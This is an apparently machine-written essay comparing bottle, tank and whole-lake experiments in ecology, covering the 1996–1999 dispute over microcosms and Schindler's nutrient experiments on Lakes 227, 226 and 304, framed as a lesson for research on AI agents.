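# Microcosm versus whole-ecosystem experiments in ecology, and their lessons for experiments on AI agents

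## Bottles, tanks and whole lakes: the experiments and the dispute

Ecologists who want to know how a lake responds to a change, such as extra fertilizer or the loss of a predator, can test that change in a bottle of lake water on a laboratory bench, in an outdoor tank, or in an entire lake. Bottles and tanks are cheap, and one person can run dozens at once. A whole-lake experiment includes everything in a real lake, but it is slow and expensive, and experimenters often get only one lake. Ecologists have disagreed for decades over how far results from bottles and tanks hold in lakes, most sharply in a handful of papers published between 1996 and 1999.

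Researchers who study AI agents have begun to face a similar choice. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts by itself, for example by sending messages, running software, or buying and selling. Researchers can watch many agents interact in a simulated world they have built, or on an open platform where the agents deal with real people and real money. Ecologists have been making this choice for longer. On several questions they have run both small and large experiments, and in some of those cases the small one gave the right answer.

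### Sizes, durations and numbers of copies

A microcosm is a small contained experimental system, such as a bottle of lake water, a jar of soil or a growth chamber with plants in it. A mesocosm is a larger contained system, typically an outdoor tank or a plastic bag hung in a lake. An enclosure is a system made by walling off part of a natural lake or pond. Some enclosures have solid plastic walls and an open bottom, so the water touches the mud. Others are mesh cages that let water through.

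No fixed volume separates a microcosm from a mesocosm. For aquatic systems, *Are natural microcosms useful model systems for ecology?* (Srivastava, Kolasa and colleagues, 2004) puts the border at about one litre and the upper limit for mesocosms at 100 litres. *Mesocosm Experiments as a Tool for Ecological Climate-Change Research* (Stewart, Dossena and colleagues, 2013) includes mesocosms of up to several thousand litres and calls its own definition "unavoidably somewhat arbitrary". *The Role of Enclosed Experimental Ecosystems ("Mesocosms") in Ocean Science* (Petersen and Kemp, 2008) describes containers from half-litre flasks to 1,300-cubic-metre plastic bags that oceanographers hung in coastal waters.

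Most experiments fall well below the top of that range. Petersen (1999), in *Implicit scaling in the design of experimental aquatic ecosystems*, collected details of 360 published experiments in enclosed aquatic systems. The median volume was 1.7 cubic metres, roughly a cube 1.2 metres on a side, and the median duration was 49 days. Many algae can divide every day or two, so 49 days covers many of their generations, but it is only about half a summer and a small part of a fish's life.

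A whole-ecosystem experiment deliberately changes an entire lake, watershed or similar unit while leaving its natural exchanges in place. According to *Evaluating Alternative Explanations in Ecosystem Experiments* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 1998), the unit has to be large enough to hold the physical, chemical and living context of the process under study. Experimenters usually follow a similar, untreated reference lake over the same years, so that they can tell the effect of the treatment from the effect of, say, a hot summer.

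As a rule of thumb, Stewart and colleagues say the smallest experiments hold less than a litre and last under a week, while the largest hold a million litres and last several decades. A million litres is 1,000 cubic metres, less than the biggest plastic bags hold. A small lake of five hectares with an average depth of four metres holds 200,000 cubic metres, more than 100,000 times the volume of the median tank.

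Petersen found that experiments in larger containers had fewer treatments and fewer replicates, which are independent systems given the same treatment. At the University of Maryland, Petersen, Kemp and colleagues (2003) built 15 cylindrical tanks of between 0.1 and 10 cubic metres, three for each of five combinations of depth and width. Whole-lake experiments commonly have one treated lake and one reference lake.

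The best-known place for such work is the Experimental Lakes Area in Ontario. In 1965 the International Joint Commission, which advises Canada and the United States on the waters they share, asked for more research on pollution of the lower Great Lakes. There was wide concern about eutrophication, the overfeeding of water with nutrients, which causes algal blooms and loss of oxygen, but little firm evidence about its cause. W. E. Johnson of the Freshwater Institute in Winnipeg persuaded the Canadian government to get that evidence by deliberately polluting clean lakes with known amounts of chosen elements. In 1968 the federal and provincial governments set aside 46 small, deep lakes and the land around them in a sparsely populated area southeast of Kenora. John Vallentyne, who led the eutrophication work, recruited a junior scientist, David Schindler, who went on to direct the projects until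 1989. The team began fertilizing its first lake, Lake 227, in 1969. The area now includes 58 lakes, and the International Institute for Sustainable Development has run it since 2014, after the federal government withdrew its funding.

### What is in a lake

Most of the lake experiments measure algae, chiefly phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in open water. Ecologists count cyanobacteria among them because these bacteria photosynthesize as algae do. Counting cells is slow, so researchers usually filter a water sample and measure the chlorophyll, the green pigment that captures light, on the filter. They use its concentration, in micrograms per litre, as a measure of the amount of algae. Besides light, algae need carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus, and the nutrient in shortest supply relative to their needs limits their growth.

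In summer the sun warms the surface of a lake. Warm water is lighter than cold, so a reasonably deep lake separates into a warm upper layer and a cold lower one, which hardly mix until the surface cools in autumn. Algae grow in the upper layer, where there is light. When they die they sink, taking their nutrients with them. Bacteria in the lower layer break down the dead cells and use up oxygen, little of which is replaced until the layers mix again. A bottle has no such layers, and a tank one metre deep seldom has any that last.

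Material that sinks collects in the sediment, the mud at the bottom. Sediment can take up phosphorus for years and release some of it later, particularly when the water above has lost its oxygen. A lake may therefore respond differently in its twentieth year of fertilization than in its first, even if the annual dose has not changed.

Lakes also exchange material with the land. Streams and groundwater bring in nutrients and dissolved organic matter from the catchment, the area of land that drains into the lake. The dissolved organic matter stains the water brown and reduces the light. How long these materials stay depends on the residence time, the average time water spends in the lake before it flows out. Within the lake, the shallow zone along the shore, where rooted plants grow, exchanges material with the open water, and fish and invertebrates move between the two.

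In the simplest lake food chain, small animals called zooplankton graze on algae, small fish eat the zooplankton, and larger fish eat the small fish. A change in the number of large fish can pass all the way down to the algae, which ecologists call a trophic cascade. Carpenter (1985) described a less obvious part of the mechanism, in which zooplankton excrete nutrients that the algae take up again. Fish that eat certain zooplankton selectively therefore change the supply of phosphorus to the algae as well as the amount of grazing. A litre of water scooped from the middle of a lake at noon contains the algae and some of the zooplankton, but no fish.

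### Control, realism and generality

Ecologists weigh control, realism and generality when they choose the size of an experiment. Petersen and colleagues define control as the ability to relate cause and effect, to replicate and to repeat an experiment. They define realism as how accurately the results mimic nature, and generality as the range of systems to which the results apply.

The first thing large experiments give up is control. In 1991 Carpenter and colleagues divided Long Lake into basins with plastic curtains to compare the effect of fertilizer under different food webs. The curtain also unintentionally changed the flow of water into the east basin, where the water turned browner and more acidic and the fish dwindled. By the time the team began adding nutrients in 1993, the east basin differed from its neighbour in its chemistry as well as its fish. In a tank experiment, they could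 have discarded the altered tank and started again.

Small experiments give up realism, and most of the dispute is about whether that matters. It is less clear whether they also give up generality. Petersen and Kemp distinguish generic mesocosms, which are small, simple and meant to test broad theories, from mesocosms that imitate one particular kind of ecosystem. They liken the first to studying human physiology in a worm and the second to studying it in a chimpanzee. In their view, the simple systems are the general ones. Bulling (2006) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Using model systems to address the biodiversity ecosystem functioning process*, arguing that the tight control that makes a model system useful also ties its results to the species and set-up in the container, so they are unlikely to apply widely.

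Both can be right. A principle tested in a flask, such as that a predator can keep two competitors alive together, may apply in many places, but the number of predators needed probably applies only to that flask. Srivastava and colleagues make a related distinction when they write that artificial microcosms reveal whether an effect can occur, which is separate from whether it does occur in nature and whether it is important there.

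### The exchange of 1996 to 1999

In 1996 the journal *Ecology* ran a group of papers on what microcosms are good for. One was *Microcosm Experiments Have Limited Relevance for Community and Ecosystem Ecology*, by Stephen Carpenter, a lake ecologist at the University of Wisconsin who had been altering the fish populations of whole lakes since the 1980s. He argued that small, short experiments exclude or distort important features of communities and ecosystems, and that without field studies at the appropriate scale they become "irrelevant and diversionary". By "diversionary" he meant that they take money and time away from experiments on lakes.

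Carpenter attached a condition to the phrase that later writers have tended to drop. *Experimental Venue and Estimation of Interaction Strength* (Chalcraft, Binckley and Resetarits, 2005), for instance, cites the phrase as a claim about microcosms and mesocosms in general. Carpenter's position allows for small experiments run alongside large ones, but leaves very little room for a research program that consists only of bottle experiments.

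John Lawton took the other side in the same group of papers. He led the research centre at Silwood Park, west of London, that had built the Ecotron, and he defended the work there as "big bottle" research. *The Ecotron* (Godfray, Thomas and colleagues, 1993), which Lawton co-wrote, describes the facility as a linked series of 16 chambers for studying populations, communities and ecosystem processes under controlled conditions. The chambers are large enough to walk into, and computers control the climate in each. The research-site register DEIMS lists soil containers there of up to 130 by 85 by 40 centimetres, or about 440 litres. The Ecotron is best known for an experiment on the loss of species from small communities of plants and animals.

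Lawton defended chamber experiments by arguing that ecology needs something between a mathematical model and a field, where weather, insects and accidents interfere. In a chamber, the experimenter can repeatedly set the same starting conditions, change only the number of species, and attribute any difference in the results to that change. Few people disputed this in 1996. Carpenter objected that a clean result from a chamber may still be a poor guide to a landscape. Repeating the experiment in the chamber cannot show whether the result holds outside it.

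Ray Drenner and Asit Mazumder replied to Carpenter in *Microcosm Experiments Have Limited Relevance for Community and Ecosystem Ecology: Comment* (1999). They defended microcosms for research and for training graduate students, and argued that little information supported the idea that microcosms are disconnected from real lakes. They also criticized the comparison Carpenter had used. Chalcraft and colleagues, citing them, say the comparison was confounded because the small and large experiments differed in more than size, so it could not show that size caused the difference in results.

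Confounding is a serious problem in this field, as a study of tadpoles shows. In 2002 the ecologist D. K. Skelly reported raising tadpoles of two frog species at different densities, some in cattle tanks and some in mesh enclosures in natural ponds. Density affected competition between the tadpoles in the tanks but had no detectable effect in the enclosures. Skelly concluded that the enclosures were more realistic. Chalcraft and colleagues found from his methods that the tanks held well water, leaf litter from hardwood forest and rabbit chow, while the enclosures held pond water and pond litter and had more shade. Any of these differences might explain the result, and Skelly could have avoided nearly all of them.

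They also objected to the mesh, because it lets through chemicals that other animals release and tadpoles react to. A one-gram snail of one species can release enough to affect other animals in 250,000 litres of water, or 500 square metres of a pond half a metre deep. Skelly's crowded and uncrowded enclosures stood in the same ponds, so tadpoles in one may have been responding to conditions in another, which could have hidden a real effect of density. The tanks were separate from one another, and they also gave more precise results. The confidence interval around the effect of density on the wood frog was at least twice as wide in the enclosures.

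Carpenter replied to Drenner and Mazumder in the same issue of *Ecology*. His side's reasoning is easiest to follow in his 1998 paper with Cole and colleagues, which starts with how people choose the size of an experiment. Statistical considerations and limited money favor small, brief experiments, because those are easy to replicate. Ecological considerations favor large, long ones, because a process usually depends on slower and wider processes around it. In their example, an experimenter studying nutrients in grassland may have to account for the slow development of the soil and for herds that migrate across a whole region.

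They add that every experimenter relies on some model to apply a result outside the experiment. The model may be a single sentence, such as "the forest will respond like a larger version of the plots". It needs fewer assumptions when the scale of the experiment is closer to the scale at which the result will be used. On this basis, Charles Krebs, an ecologist at the University of British Columbia, advises anyone planning a model-system study to ask first whether the process can show up at all in the space and time available.

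This is a good argument for caution about bottles, but it does not establish that they give wrong answers, and Drenner and Mazumder were entitled to ask for evidence that they do. That evidence has to come from questions that researchers have studied with both small-scale and whole-ecosystem experiments. Schindler had three decades of such work at the Experimental Lakes Area to draw on. *Whole-Ecosystem Experiments: Replication Versus Realism* (Schindler, 1998) compared the bottle and mesocosm results with what had happened in the lakes. It concluded that experimenters often get "highly replicable, but spurious, answers" from small systems unless they can cleverly design them to mimic the main processes and species of the large one.

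He gave three causes. First, the containers are too small to include whole communities, in particular predators and animals that are active at night. (Some invertebrates spend the day near the bottom and rise after dark, so a daytime water sample misses them.) Second, experiments end before slow-responding organisms and slow chemical processes have shown their effects. A 49-day run will not reveal a build-up in the sediment that takes ten years. Third, the experiments lose the exchange between the shore zone and open water and between the lake and its catchment, both of which are absent from a sealed bottle.

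The phrase "highly replicable, but spurious" can sound like a contradiction, and a little algebra helps. Suppose that adding phosphorus raises chlorophyll in some lake by an amount E. The average result from n tanks will be

E + b + e

where b is the error that all the tanks share because they all lack the same thing, such as mud or fish, and e is the chance variation between tanks. As the experimenter adds tanks, e shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with 16 tanks it is typically a quarter of what it would be with one. The shared error b does not shrink at all. The experimenter ends up with 16 tanks in close agreement and no sign in the data that anything is missing. The experimenter with one treated lake has a different problem. There b is close to zero, at least for that lake, but with n = 1 the size of e is anyone's guess unless there are good records from earlier years or from a reference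 lake. Taking many samples from the one lake and counting them as many lakes, a mistake that ecologists call pseudoreplication, does not help.

Schindler's evidence also has limits. His cases come from small lakes on hard, ancient rock at one research station, which he had run for two decades. He acknowledged that results from small lakes also need correcting before anyone applies them to large ones, a conclusion he drew from work on lakes of many sizes. Petersen and colleagues make the same criticism of whole-lake experiments in general, since experimental lakes tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than the waters people want to manage.

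In nature, nitrogen and phosphorus tend to rise and fall together, so surveys of lakes could not separate their roles in eutrophication. Stewart and colleagues, citing Schindler himself, note that the most important whole-lake experiments on this question became possible only after extensive mesocosm work had supported the central idea. Srivastava and colleagues recommend screening ideas in small natural systems, such as rock pools, before spending money on experiments in a forest or a lake.

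Stewart and colleagues, who built a database of 267 research articles on climate change and mesocosms, think climate researchers were slow to take up mesocosms partly because of cost and partly because of early concerns about relevance like Carpenter's. They add that those concerns eased somewhat because later tank experiments reproduced some patterns from global surveys. But Spivak (2011) still cited both sides of the dispute more than a decade after the exchange in *Ecology*.

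### What it would mean to predict a lake

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "predict" vaguely. Suppose someone doubles the phosphorus in a set of tanks, and chlorophyll triples within two weeks. The weakest claim about a lake is that its chlorophyll will also rise. Predicting the direction of change is enough for screening, and may be all a regulator needs to decide which pollutant to worry about. Srivastava and colleagues ask only for rough agreement between the small system and the large one, enough to show that an effect is worth investigating in the lake.

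A stronger claim is about the size of the effect, for example that chlorophyll in the lake will also triple, or will rise by an amount that can be calculated from the tanks. Anyone setting a legal limit on phosphorus needs an estimate of size. That estimate is easy to get wrong even when the direction is right, because fish, depth and brown water all change how much algae a given dose of phosphorus supports.

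The third claim is about timing. Two weeks in a tank might correspond to two weeks in a lake or to six summers, and the rise might last or fade as the lake adjusts. Timing can also make the other two claims wrong. If a slow process eventually outweighs an opposing fast one, the direction seen in the tank will be right for July but wrong for the decade as a whole, and an experimenter who stopped after 49 days would have no way to know.

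Checking any of these claims requires a good measurement of the real system, which is hard to get. Skelly judged his tanks and enclosures by which of them better predicted the weight of wood frog tadpoles in the ponds. Chalcraft and colleagues objected that the enclosures stood in those same ponds, so the standard was not independent of the enclosures. They also found that the graph's curves for the tanks and enclosures plotted weight against the number of tadpoles at the start, while the point for the wild tadpoles, at about 44 per square metre, used a count from the ponds after many had probably died.

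They calculated that the tanks and the enclosures would have come equally close to the wild weight if the ponds had started with about 91 tadpoles per square metre, which implies that 48 percent survived. Published estimates of survival from egg to young frog in natural ponds range from 0.07 to 8 percent. If survival in Skelly's ponds was anywhere near that range, the starting density was far higher than 91 and the tanks were the better predictor. The question remains open because it is unclear when in the season the count took place.

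## Carbon or phosphorus: bottle tests against Lakes 227, 226 and 304

In August 1964 the oxygen disappeared from the bottom water across about 2,600 square miles of Lake Erie, roughly a quarter of the lake. According to Eberly's 1974 talk, *History of the Phosphate Detergent Ban in Indiana*, this set off a decade of argument over laundry detergent. Detergent powders contained phosphates, which passed through the sewers into the lakes. Prince and Bruce (1972), in *Development of Nutrient Control Policies in Canada*, attributed about 40 percent of the phosphorus entering Lakes Erie and Ontario to detergents. In 1969 advisers to the International Joint Commission recommended that manufacturers replace the phosphates by 1972.

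The Commission held public hearings on the proposal early in 1970. Industry representatives and some scientists opposed it, partly on the ground that sewage plants could remove the phosphate instead. They also argued that phosphorus was the wrong target because a shortage of carbon limited algal growth.

### The argument for carbon

L. E. Kuentzel, a researcher at the Wyandotte Chemical Corporation in Michigan, set out the carbon argument most fully in *Bacteria, Carbon Dioxide, and Algal Blooms* (Kuentzel, 1969). Algae need about two grams of carbon dioxide to grow by one gram, but lake water in balance with the air contains at most about one milligram of the dissolved gas per litre. Kuentzel thought the air replaced it too slowly to feed a large bloom, and he proposed that bacteria supply the rest as they break down sewage and other organic matter.

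Kuentzel's laboratory evidence came from W. Lange of the University of Cincinnati, who had grown cultures of the cyanobacterium *Microcystis*. Adding sugar made the algae grow much better, but only if the culture also contained bacteria. Adding carbon dioxide worked about as well as sugar and bacteria together, and adding phosphorus did nothing. Kuentzel concluded that carbon dioxide was the limiting factor and that taking phosphorus out of sewage "will not be very effective" unless treatment plants put equal effort into removing organic matter. He did not object to removing phosphorus, but opponents of the detergent limits used his argument.

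He also cited an algal bloom in Lake Sebasticook, Maine. At its peak, a litre of water contained 56 milligrams of algae by dry weight, and he wrote that most of it had grown in a single August day. By his calculation, this took 110 milligrams of carbon dioxide per litre, over a hundred times what the water could hold in balance with the air. Dissolved phosphorus in the upper water stayed at or below 0.01 milligrams per litre through the summer, which he took to mean that a bloom needs very little phosphorus.

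Algae contain roughly 40 grams of carbon for every gram of phosphorus. Since 110 milligrams of carbon dioxide contains 30 milligrams of carbon, the algae in that litre must have contained about 0.75 milligrams of phosphorus, 75 times as much as was dissolved around them. A low reading for dissolved phosphorus can mean that the algae have already taken it up.

The one-day bloom is doubtful too. Inland Waters Branch's *The Control of Eutrophication* (1970), a short guide by Canadian government scientists for legislators, gives 20 to 30 percent a day as the normal growth rate in a major bloom. At that rate algae take about three days to double. The guide says people were confusing growth with accumulation. In calm weather, algae that have grown over many days through a deep layer of water collect near the surface, and a sample taken there makes them seem to have appeared all at once.

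The industry had paid for some of the evidence on its side. Eberly reports that the Soap and Detergent Association paid an economist $5,000 for a widely quoted article on algae, and that Procter and Gamble funded two University of North Carolina researchers who grew algae in waste water from laundry. The researchers concluded that removing detergent phosphate would make no practical difference. The funding does not show that their culture results were wrong, but it was a good reason to check them, and a lake was the obvious place to do so.

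### Lake 227

David Schindler's team at the Experimental Lakes Area surveyed more than 50 small lakes in 1968. Schindler recalled in an interview with Sridhar (2018, *Revisiting Schindler 1977*) that Lake 227 had the lowest carbon content anyone had recorded. The team chose it because, if a shortage of carbon could prevent a bloom in any lake, it should prevent one there. They therefore decided to add phosphorus and nitrogen but no carbon.

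The lake covers about five hectares and is at most ten metres deep. In midsummer its upper layer contained about 50 micromoles per litre of dissolved inorganic carbon (carbon dioxide, bicarbonate and carbonate combined), only 2 to 3 percent of the concentration in the lower Great Lakes. A micromole is a fixed number of atoms or molecules, so it allows a direct comparison between elements.

From 1969, the team added 0.5 grams of phosphorus and 6.9 grams of nitrogen per square metre of lake surface each year, spread over 21 weeks (Schindler 1974, *Eutrophication and Recovery in Experimental Lakes*). This came to about 25 kilograms of phosphorus and 345 of nitrogen for the whole lake. These amounts were five to ten times what the lake would receive naturally, and similar to the enrichment of the Great Lakes. No road reached the lakes, so crews hauled the chemicals across the ice in winter, or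 flew them in by helicopter, and stored them on the shore until summer.

Lake 227 turned green within weeks. Untreated lakes in the area have 1 to 5 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre in midsummer, and most experts call a lake eutrophic when blooms above 30 become common. In Lake 227, blooms above 100 became common, and chlorophyll reached 300 for short periods. The concentration of dissolved phosphate did not rise, because the plankton took up each addition within minutes.

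Schindler, Lean and Fee also ran bottle tests on water from Lake 227. They used a standard method of adding a little radioactive carbon to a bottle of lake water, leaving the bottle in the light, and measuring how much of the carbon the algae took up. In *Nutrient cycling in freshwater ecosystems* (1975), they report that the tests indicated a shortage of carbon for much of a typical day. The lake was in full bloom at the time, although nobody had added any carbon to it. They concluded that eutrophication had caused the shortage. The algae had become so abundant on the added phosphorus and nitrogen that they were using up carbon dioxide faster than it arrived.

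### Where the carbon came from

Carbon dioxide moves between air and water at a rate that depends on the difference in concentration:

F = k (C_air − C_water)

Here F is the amount of carbon dioxide entering each square metre of lake per day, C_air is the concentration the surface water would have if it were in balance with the air, C_water is the concentration it actually has, and k is a speed that depends largely on the wind. Algae lower C_water when they photosynthesize, which widens the difference, so more gas enters. When a lake has very little carbon dioxide, the air is therefore supplying it at close to the highest rate the wind allows. At high pH, chemical reactions in the water can speed this up further. In a stoppered bottle, k is zero because no gas can enter from the air outside.

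In *Atmospheric carbon dioxide* (1972), Schindler and four colleagues measured F on the fertilized lake in two ways. They compared the carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus in the suspended particles after each weekly addition, which showed how much carbon the algae had gained, whatever its source. They also tracked the loss of radon, an inert radioactive gas that escapes through the surface at a speed related to that of carbon dioxide. Both methods gave about 0.2 grams of carbon per square metre per day.

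A worked example shows how little a bottle can do without that supply. Algae contain on average about 106 carbon atoms for each phosphorus atom. If a sealed bottle starts with 50 micromoles of inorganic carbon per litre, the algae in it can use at most

50 / 106 = 0.47 micromoles of phosphorus per litre

before the carbon runs out. A micromole of phosphorus weighs 31 micrograms, so this is about 15 micrograms per litre. If each weekly dose mixed through the top three metres of Lake 227, it would add about 8 micrograms per litre. A bottle could therefore use about two weeks' worth. After that, more phosphorus would do nothing and more carbon dioxide would make the algae grow, which is what Lange saw in his cultures.

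The bottle also limits how green the water can get. Fifty micromoles of carbon weighs 600 micrograms. As a rule of thumb, algae contain 30 to 100 micrograms of carbon per microgram of chlorophyll, so the bottle can produce only 6 to 20 micrograms of new chlorophyll per litre. The blooms in the lake were at least five times as dense. Water taken from the lake mid-bloom would have started with even less carbon than 50 micromoles.

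In the lake, by contrast, the air alone could have supplied the bloom's carbon. At 0.2 grams a day, about 29 grams of carbon per square metre would enter in 21 weeks, and building algae from the year's 0.5 grams of phosphorus takes about 20 grams. This is a rough check, since the rate changes with the weather and algae use some of the phosphorus more than once in a summer. But reuse does not change the balance much, because bacteria release carbon along with the phosphorus when they break down dead algae.

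The lake also builds up a stock of carbon. Some of the carbon that enters from the air sinks with dead algae, and the autumn mixing brings part of it back to the surface as carbon dioxide. Water stays in Lake 227 for about four years, long enough for much of this carbon to remain the following summer. According to *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* (Schindler, 2012), carbon from the air and recycled carbon made up the lake's carbon deficit over several years. An experiment that lasts a few days can't include that process, even in an open container.

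### Proximate and ultimate limitation

Ecologists now explain the difference between the two results by distinguishing two kinds of limiting nutrient, a distinction Schindler credits to Peter Vitousek and colleagues. Adding the proximate limiting nutrient raises algal growth within hours or days, while the supply of the ultimate limiting nutrient sets the amount of algae over years. In Lake 227, carbon was often the proximate limiting nutrient but not the ultimate one, because the lake could draw more carbon from the air. Phosphorus has no comparable source in the air, so a lake that receives less phosphorus from its catchment cannot make up the difference from the air.

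The bottle tests correctly showed that algae in that water, at that hour, were short of carbon. The mistake was to infer that a lake would stop producing blooms if it ran short of carbon, or would go on producing them if it received less phosphorus. That inference assumes that the lake's carbon supply is as fixed as the bottle's. Running more bottles would not have exposed the error, because the carbon supply in each of them would also have been fixed.

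Bottles can still be useful for showing what algae lack at the moment, such as why photosynthesis slows in the afternoon. Carbon shortage also happens outside bottles. *Carbon dioxide stimulates lake primary production* (2018) describes an experiment in large ponds in which the supply of carbon dioxide was a key driver of gross primary production, the total photosynthesis of the system. This is consistent with Lake 227, because extra carbon dioxide can speed up photosynthesis while phosphorus still sets how much algae a lake supports over the years. But it would be wrong to conclude from Schindler's work that carbon does not matter in lakes.

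### Lakes 226 and 304

Because the team had added phosphorus and nitrogen to Lake 227 together, either or both could have caused the bloom. They first tested this in enclosures of two to three cubic metres in the same lake, where no bloom formed without phosphorus. They then tested this small-scale result on a whole lake.

Lake 226 has two similar basins joined by a narrow neck. In 1973 the team closed the neck with a curtain of reinforced vinyl, 60 metres long and 6 metres deep, which they sealed into the mud and fastened to the rock. They added nitrogen and carbon to both basins, the carbon in the form of sugar, and phosphorus to the northeast basin only. Lake 304 had no curtain. There the team added all three nutrients in 1971 and 1972, then stopped the phosphorus and continued with the other two. Schindler's 1974 paper gives the doses, in grams per square metre per year:

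| Lake and period | Phosphorus | Nitrogen | Carbon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227, from 1969 | 0.5 | 6.9 | none | Blooms, often above 100 µg chlorophyll per litre |
| 226 northeast, 1973 | 0.59 | 3.16 | 6.05 | Bloom within two months |
| 226 southwest, 1973 | none | 3.16 | 6.05 | Algae much as before |
| 304, 1971–1972 | 0.40 | 5.2 | 5.5 | Bloom |
| 304, 1973 | none | 5.2 | 5.5 | Nearly complete recovery |

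An aerial photograph of Lake 226 from 4 September 1973 became the best-known picture in the field. It shows the northeast basin covered with a bloom of the cyanobacterium *Anabaena* and the southwest basin clear. Water clarity also fell in the northeast basin but not in the southwest basin. A disk lowered into the northeast basin disappeared from view at about 3.8 metres in 1971 and at 1.9 metres in 1974.

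If carbon limited algal growth, as Kuentzel proposed, the algae in the southwest basin should have bloomed. Bacteria there had sugar to turn into carbon dioxide, as in Lange's cultures, and the algae also had extra nitrogen. But the algae did not increase in the first year.

Algae in the southwest basin rose modestly between 1973 and 1980 compared with an untreated lake, according to a figure in a Macmillan textbook based on measurements by Findlay and Kasian. The rise in the northeast basin was much larger, and algae there fell back to about the level of the untreated lake after the phosphorus additions stopped in 1980. Some critics of Schindler have attributed the modest rise to the nitrogen. He answered in 2012 that the curtain had leaked phosphorus several times and that a forest fire had added more from the catchment. Both explanations are plausible, and data from one lake with a leaky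 curtain are not enough to choose between them. The leak would also have made the two basins more alike, so it cannot explain the large difference between them.

Lake 304 is in some ways stronger evidence, because the team reversed the treatment. Algae increased when the team added phosphorus and returned close to their original amount and mix of species when it stopped, although it kept adding nitrogen and carbon. The team added phosphorus again in 1975 and 1976, this time with nitrate, and chlorophyll rose again, then fell quickly once the additions ended. Warm summers or other accidents could explain these results only if they had coincided with the team's decisions four times in a row.

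The reversal was also more directly relevant to policy, because limiting phosphate in detergents reduces phosphorus in lakes that already have too much, whereas most bottle tests add nutrients. Lake 304 showed that removing phosphorus alone could end a bloom, even with the nitrogen and carbon left in place.

### What governments did

Canada began limiting phosphate in detergents before it had results from Lakes 226 and 304. Parliament passed the Canada Water Act in the early summer of 1970, allowing the government to limit nutrients in cleaning products. The first limit took effect on 1 August and held laundry detergents to 20 percent phosphate, measured as phosphorus pentoxide. Most powders had contained between 16 and 38 percent. In 1973 the government cut the limit to about a quarter of that first level.

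In 1970, the only evidence legislators had from the new experiments came from the first summer at Lake 227. The Inland Waters Branch's guide mentions it in one sentence, as blooms in lakes with less than one milligram of carbon per litre. The guide relied more on calculations for Lake Erie, where sewage added about 75,000 tons of carbon a year and the bicarbonate already in the lake contained roughly 150 times as much. It also repeated John Vallentyne's point that bicarbonate in the lower Great Lakes had hardly changed in a century while algae had increased enormously, which made bicarbonate a poor explanation for the increase.

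These were good arguments, but some of the figures were shaky. The guide put the algae in Lake Erie at 4.9 million tons at the height of the season. Two years later Prince and Bruce gave an average of about 60,000 tons in the top five metres. The comparison between carbon in sewage and carbon in bicarbonate does not depend on either number.

The United States moved more slowly. Procter and Gamble had been replacing some of its phosphate with the compound NTA, but in September 1971 the Surgeon General declined to approve NTA and advised people to go back to phosphate detergents. Congress did not pass a limit, so states and cities passed their own. Indiana was the first state to ban phosphorus in laundry detergent completely, from January 1973. When Schindler wrote his 1974 paper, Indiana, New York and Michigan were the only states in the Great Lakes basin with such laws. He addressed the paper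 to the others, arguing that limiting phosphorus in detergents could halve the amount entering the Great Lakes. In August 1974 the International Society of Limnology, the main body of lake scientists, called for phosphorus controls. According to Eberly, it had never before taken a position on a question that politicians would decide.

Schindler told Sridhar that his work led directly to the phosphorus provisions of the 1978 Great Lakes agreement between Canada and the United States. He was not a neutral judge of his own influence, and others also opposed the carbon theory. The textbook chapter *The Phosphorus Cycle* credits a 1970 rebuttal by Vallentyne, many later studies and a national symposium with ending the controversy.

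Reducing phosphorus worked in many places, including Lakes Erie, Ontario, Geneva and Constance, but it usually took much longer than Lake 304 had suggested. In 1974 Schindler wrote that governments might solve the problem "simply and swiftly", partly because the mud in Lake 227 had returned little or no phosphorus to the water even after months without oxygen. By 2012 he was citing a review of 35 lakes in which most took 10 to 15 years to settle after the inputs fell, mainly because their mud kept releasing phosphorus. In some shallow lakes with little iron, the mud can supply 90 percent of the phosphorus that enters the water in summer. Lake 304 had received extra phosphorus for only two years before the team first stopped adding it, while many of the lakes in the review had received it for decades.

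## Nitrogen: a lake experiment of five decades against five-year tank experiments

The Lake 304 experiment showed that algae decline when a lake stops receiving phosphorus, even if it still receives nitrogen, but it didn't show whether cutting nitrogen would work too. Sewage and farm runoff contain both nutrients, and removing both from sewage can cost several times as much as removing phosphorus alone. In 1975 David Schindler's team began the opposite test in Lake 227, cutting the nitrogen and keeping the phosphorus.

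### Lake 227 after 1974

Algae contain about seven grams of nitrogen for every gram of phosphorus. Until 1974 the fertilizer for Lake 227 had 12 grams of nitrogen per gram of phosphorus, more than the algae could use. The team cut this to about five grams in 1975 and to zero in 1990. Schindler, Hecky and colleagues (2008), in *Eutrophication of lakes cannot be controlled by reducing nitrogen input*, reported the results up to 2005:

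| Years | Nitrogen added (kg a year) | Phosphorus added (kg a year) | Total nitrogen in the surface water (µg per litre) | Nitrogen fixation (g per square metre a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1974 | 249–308 | 21–25 | 825 | negligible |
| 1975–1989 | 110 | 20–24 | about 1,200 from 1978 | up to about 1, later 0.5–0.6 |
| 1990–2005 | 0 | 24–32 | slow fall to about 800 | mostly about 1, then 2 in 2004–2005 |

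(The early nitrogen doses are about a tenth lower than those in Schindler's 1974 paper.)

If nitrogen had set the amount of algae, the algae should have declined after the team cut nitrogen additions in 1975 and again after it stopped them in 1990. Instead, cyanobacteria that can fix nitrogen, or convert nitrogen gas into a usable form, became common within weeks of the first cut, though the team had found none in the lake before. They fix nitrogen in heterocysts, cells that protect the nitrogen-fixing enzyme from oxygen. Fixation takes a lot of energy, so they use dissolved nitrogen first when there is any. Fixing 2 grams per square metre each year adds 100 kilograms of nitrogen to a five-hectare lake, nearly as much as the 110 kilograms a year that the team stopped adding.

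The team measured the amount of algae by counting and sizing cells under a microscope. The amount averaged 9.3 grams per cubic metre over the 37 years and did not differ significantly between the periods. Yearly values ranged from 1.5 to 39 grams, so this variation could have hidden a modest effect of nitrogen, but not a large one. The lowest value came in 1996, after the team had put pike in the lake. The pike ate all the minnows, and the zooplankton multiplied and grazed down the algae.

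The chlorophyll record differs slightly. Annual averages ranged from 17 to 59 micrograms per litre, with the higher ones when the fertilizer was rich in nitrogen. Algae short of nitrogen make less chlorophyll for their weight, so chlorophyll can fall without any loss of algae. For this reason, Schindler and colleagues warned that experiments measuring only chlorophyll may mislead.

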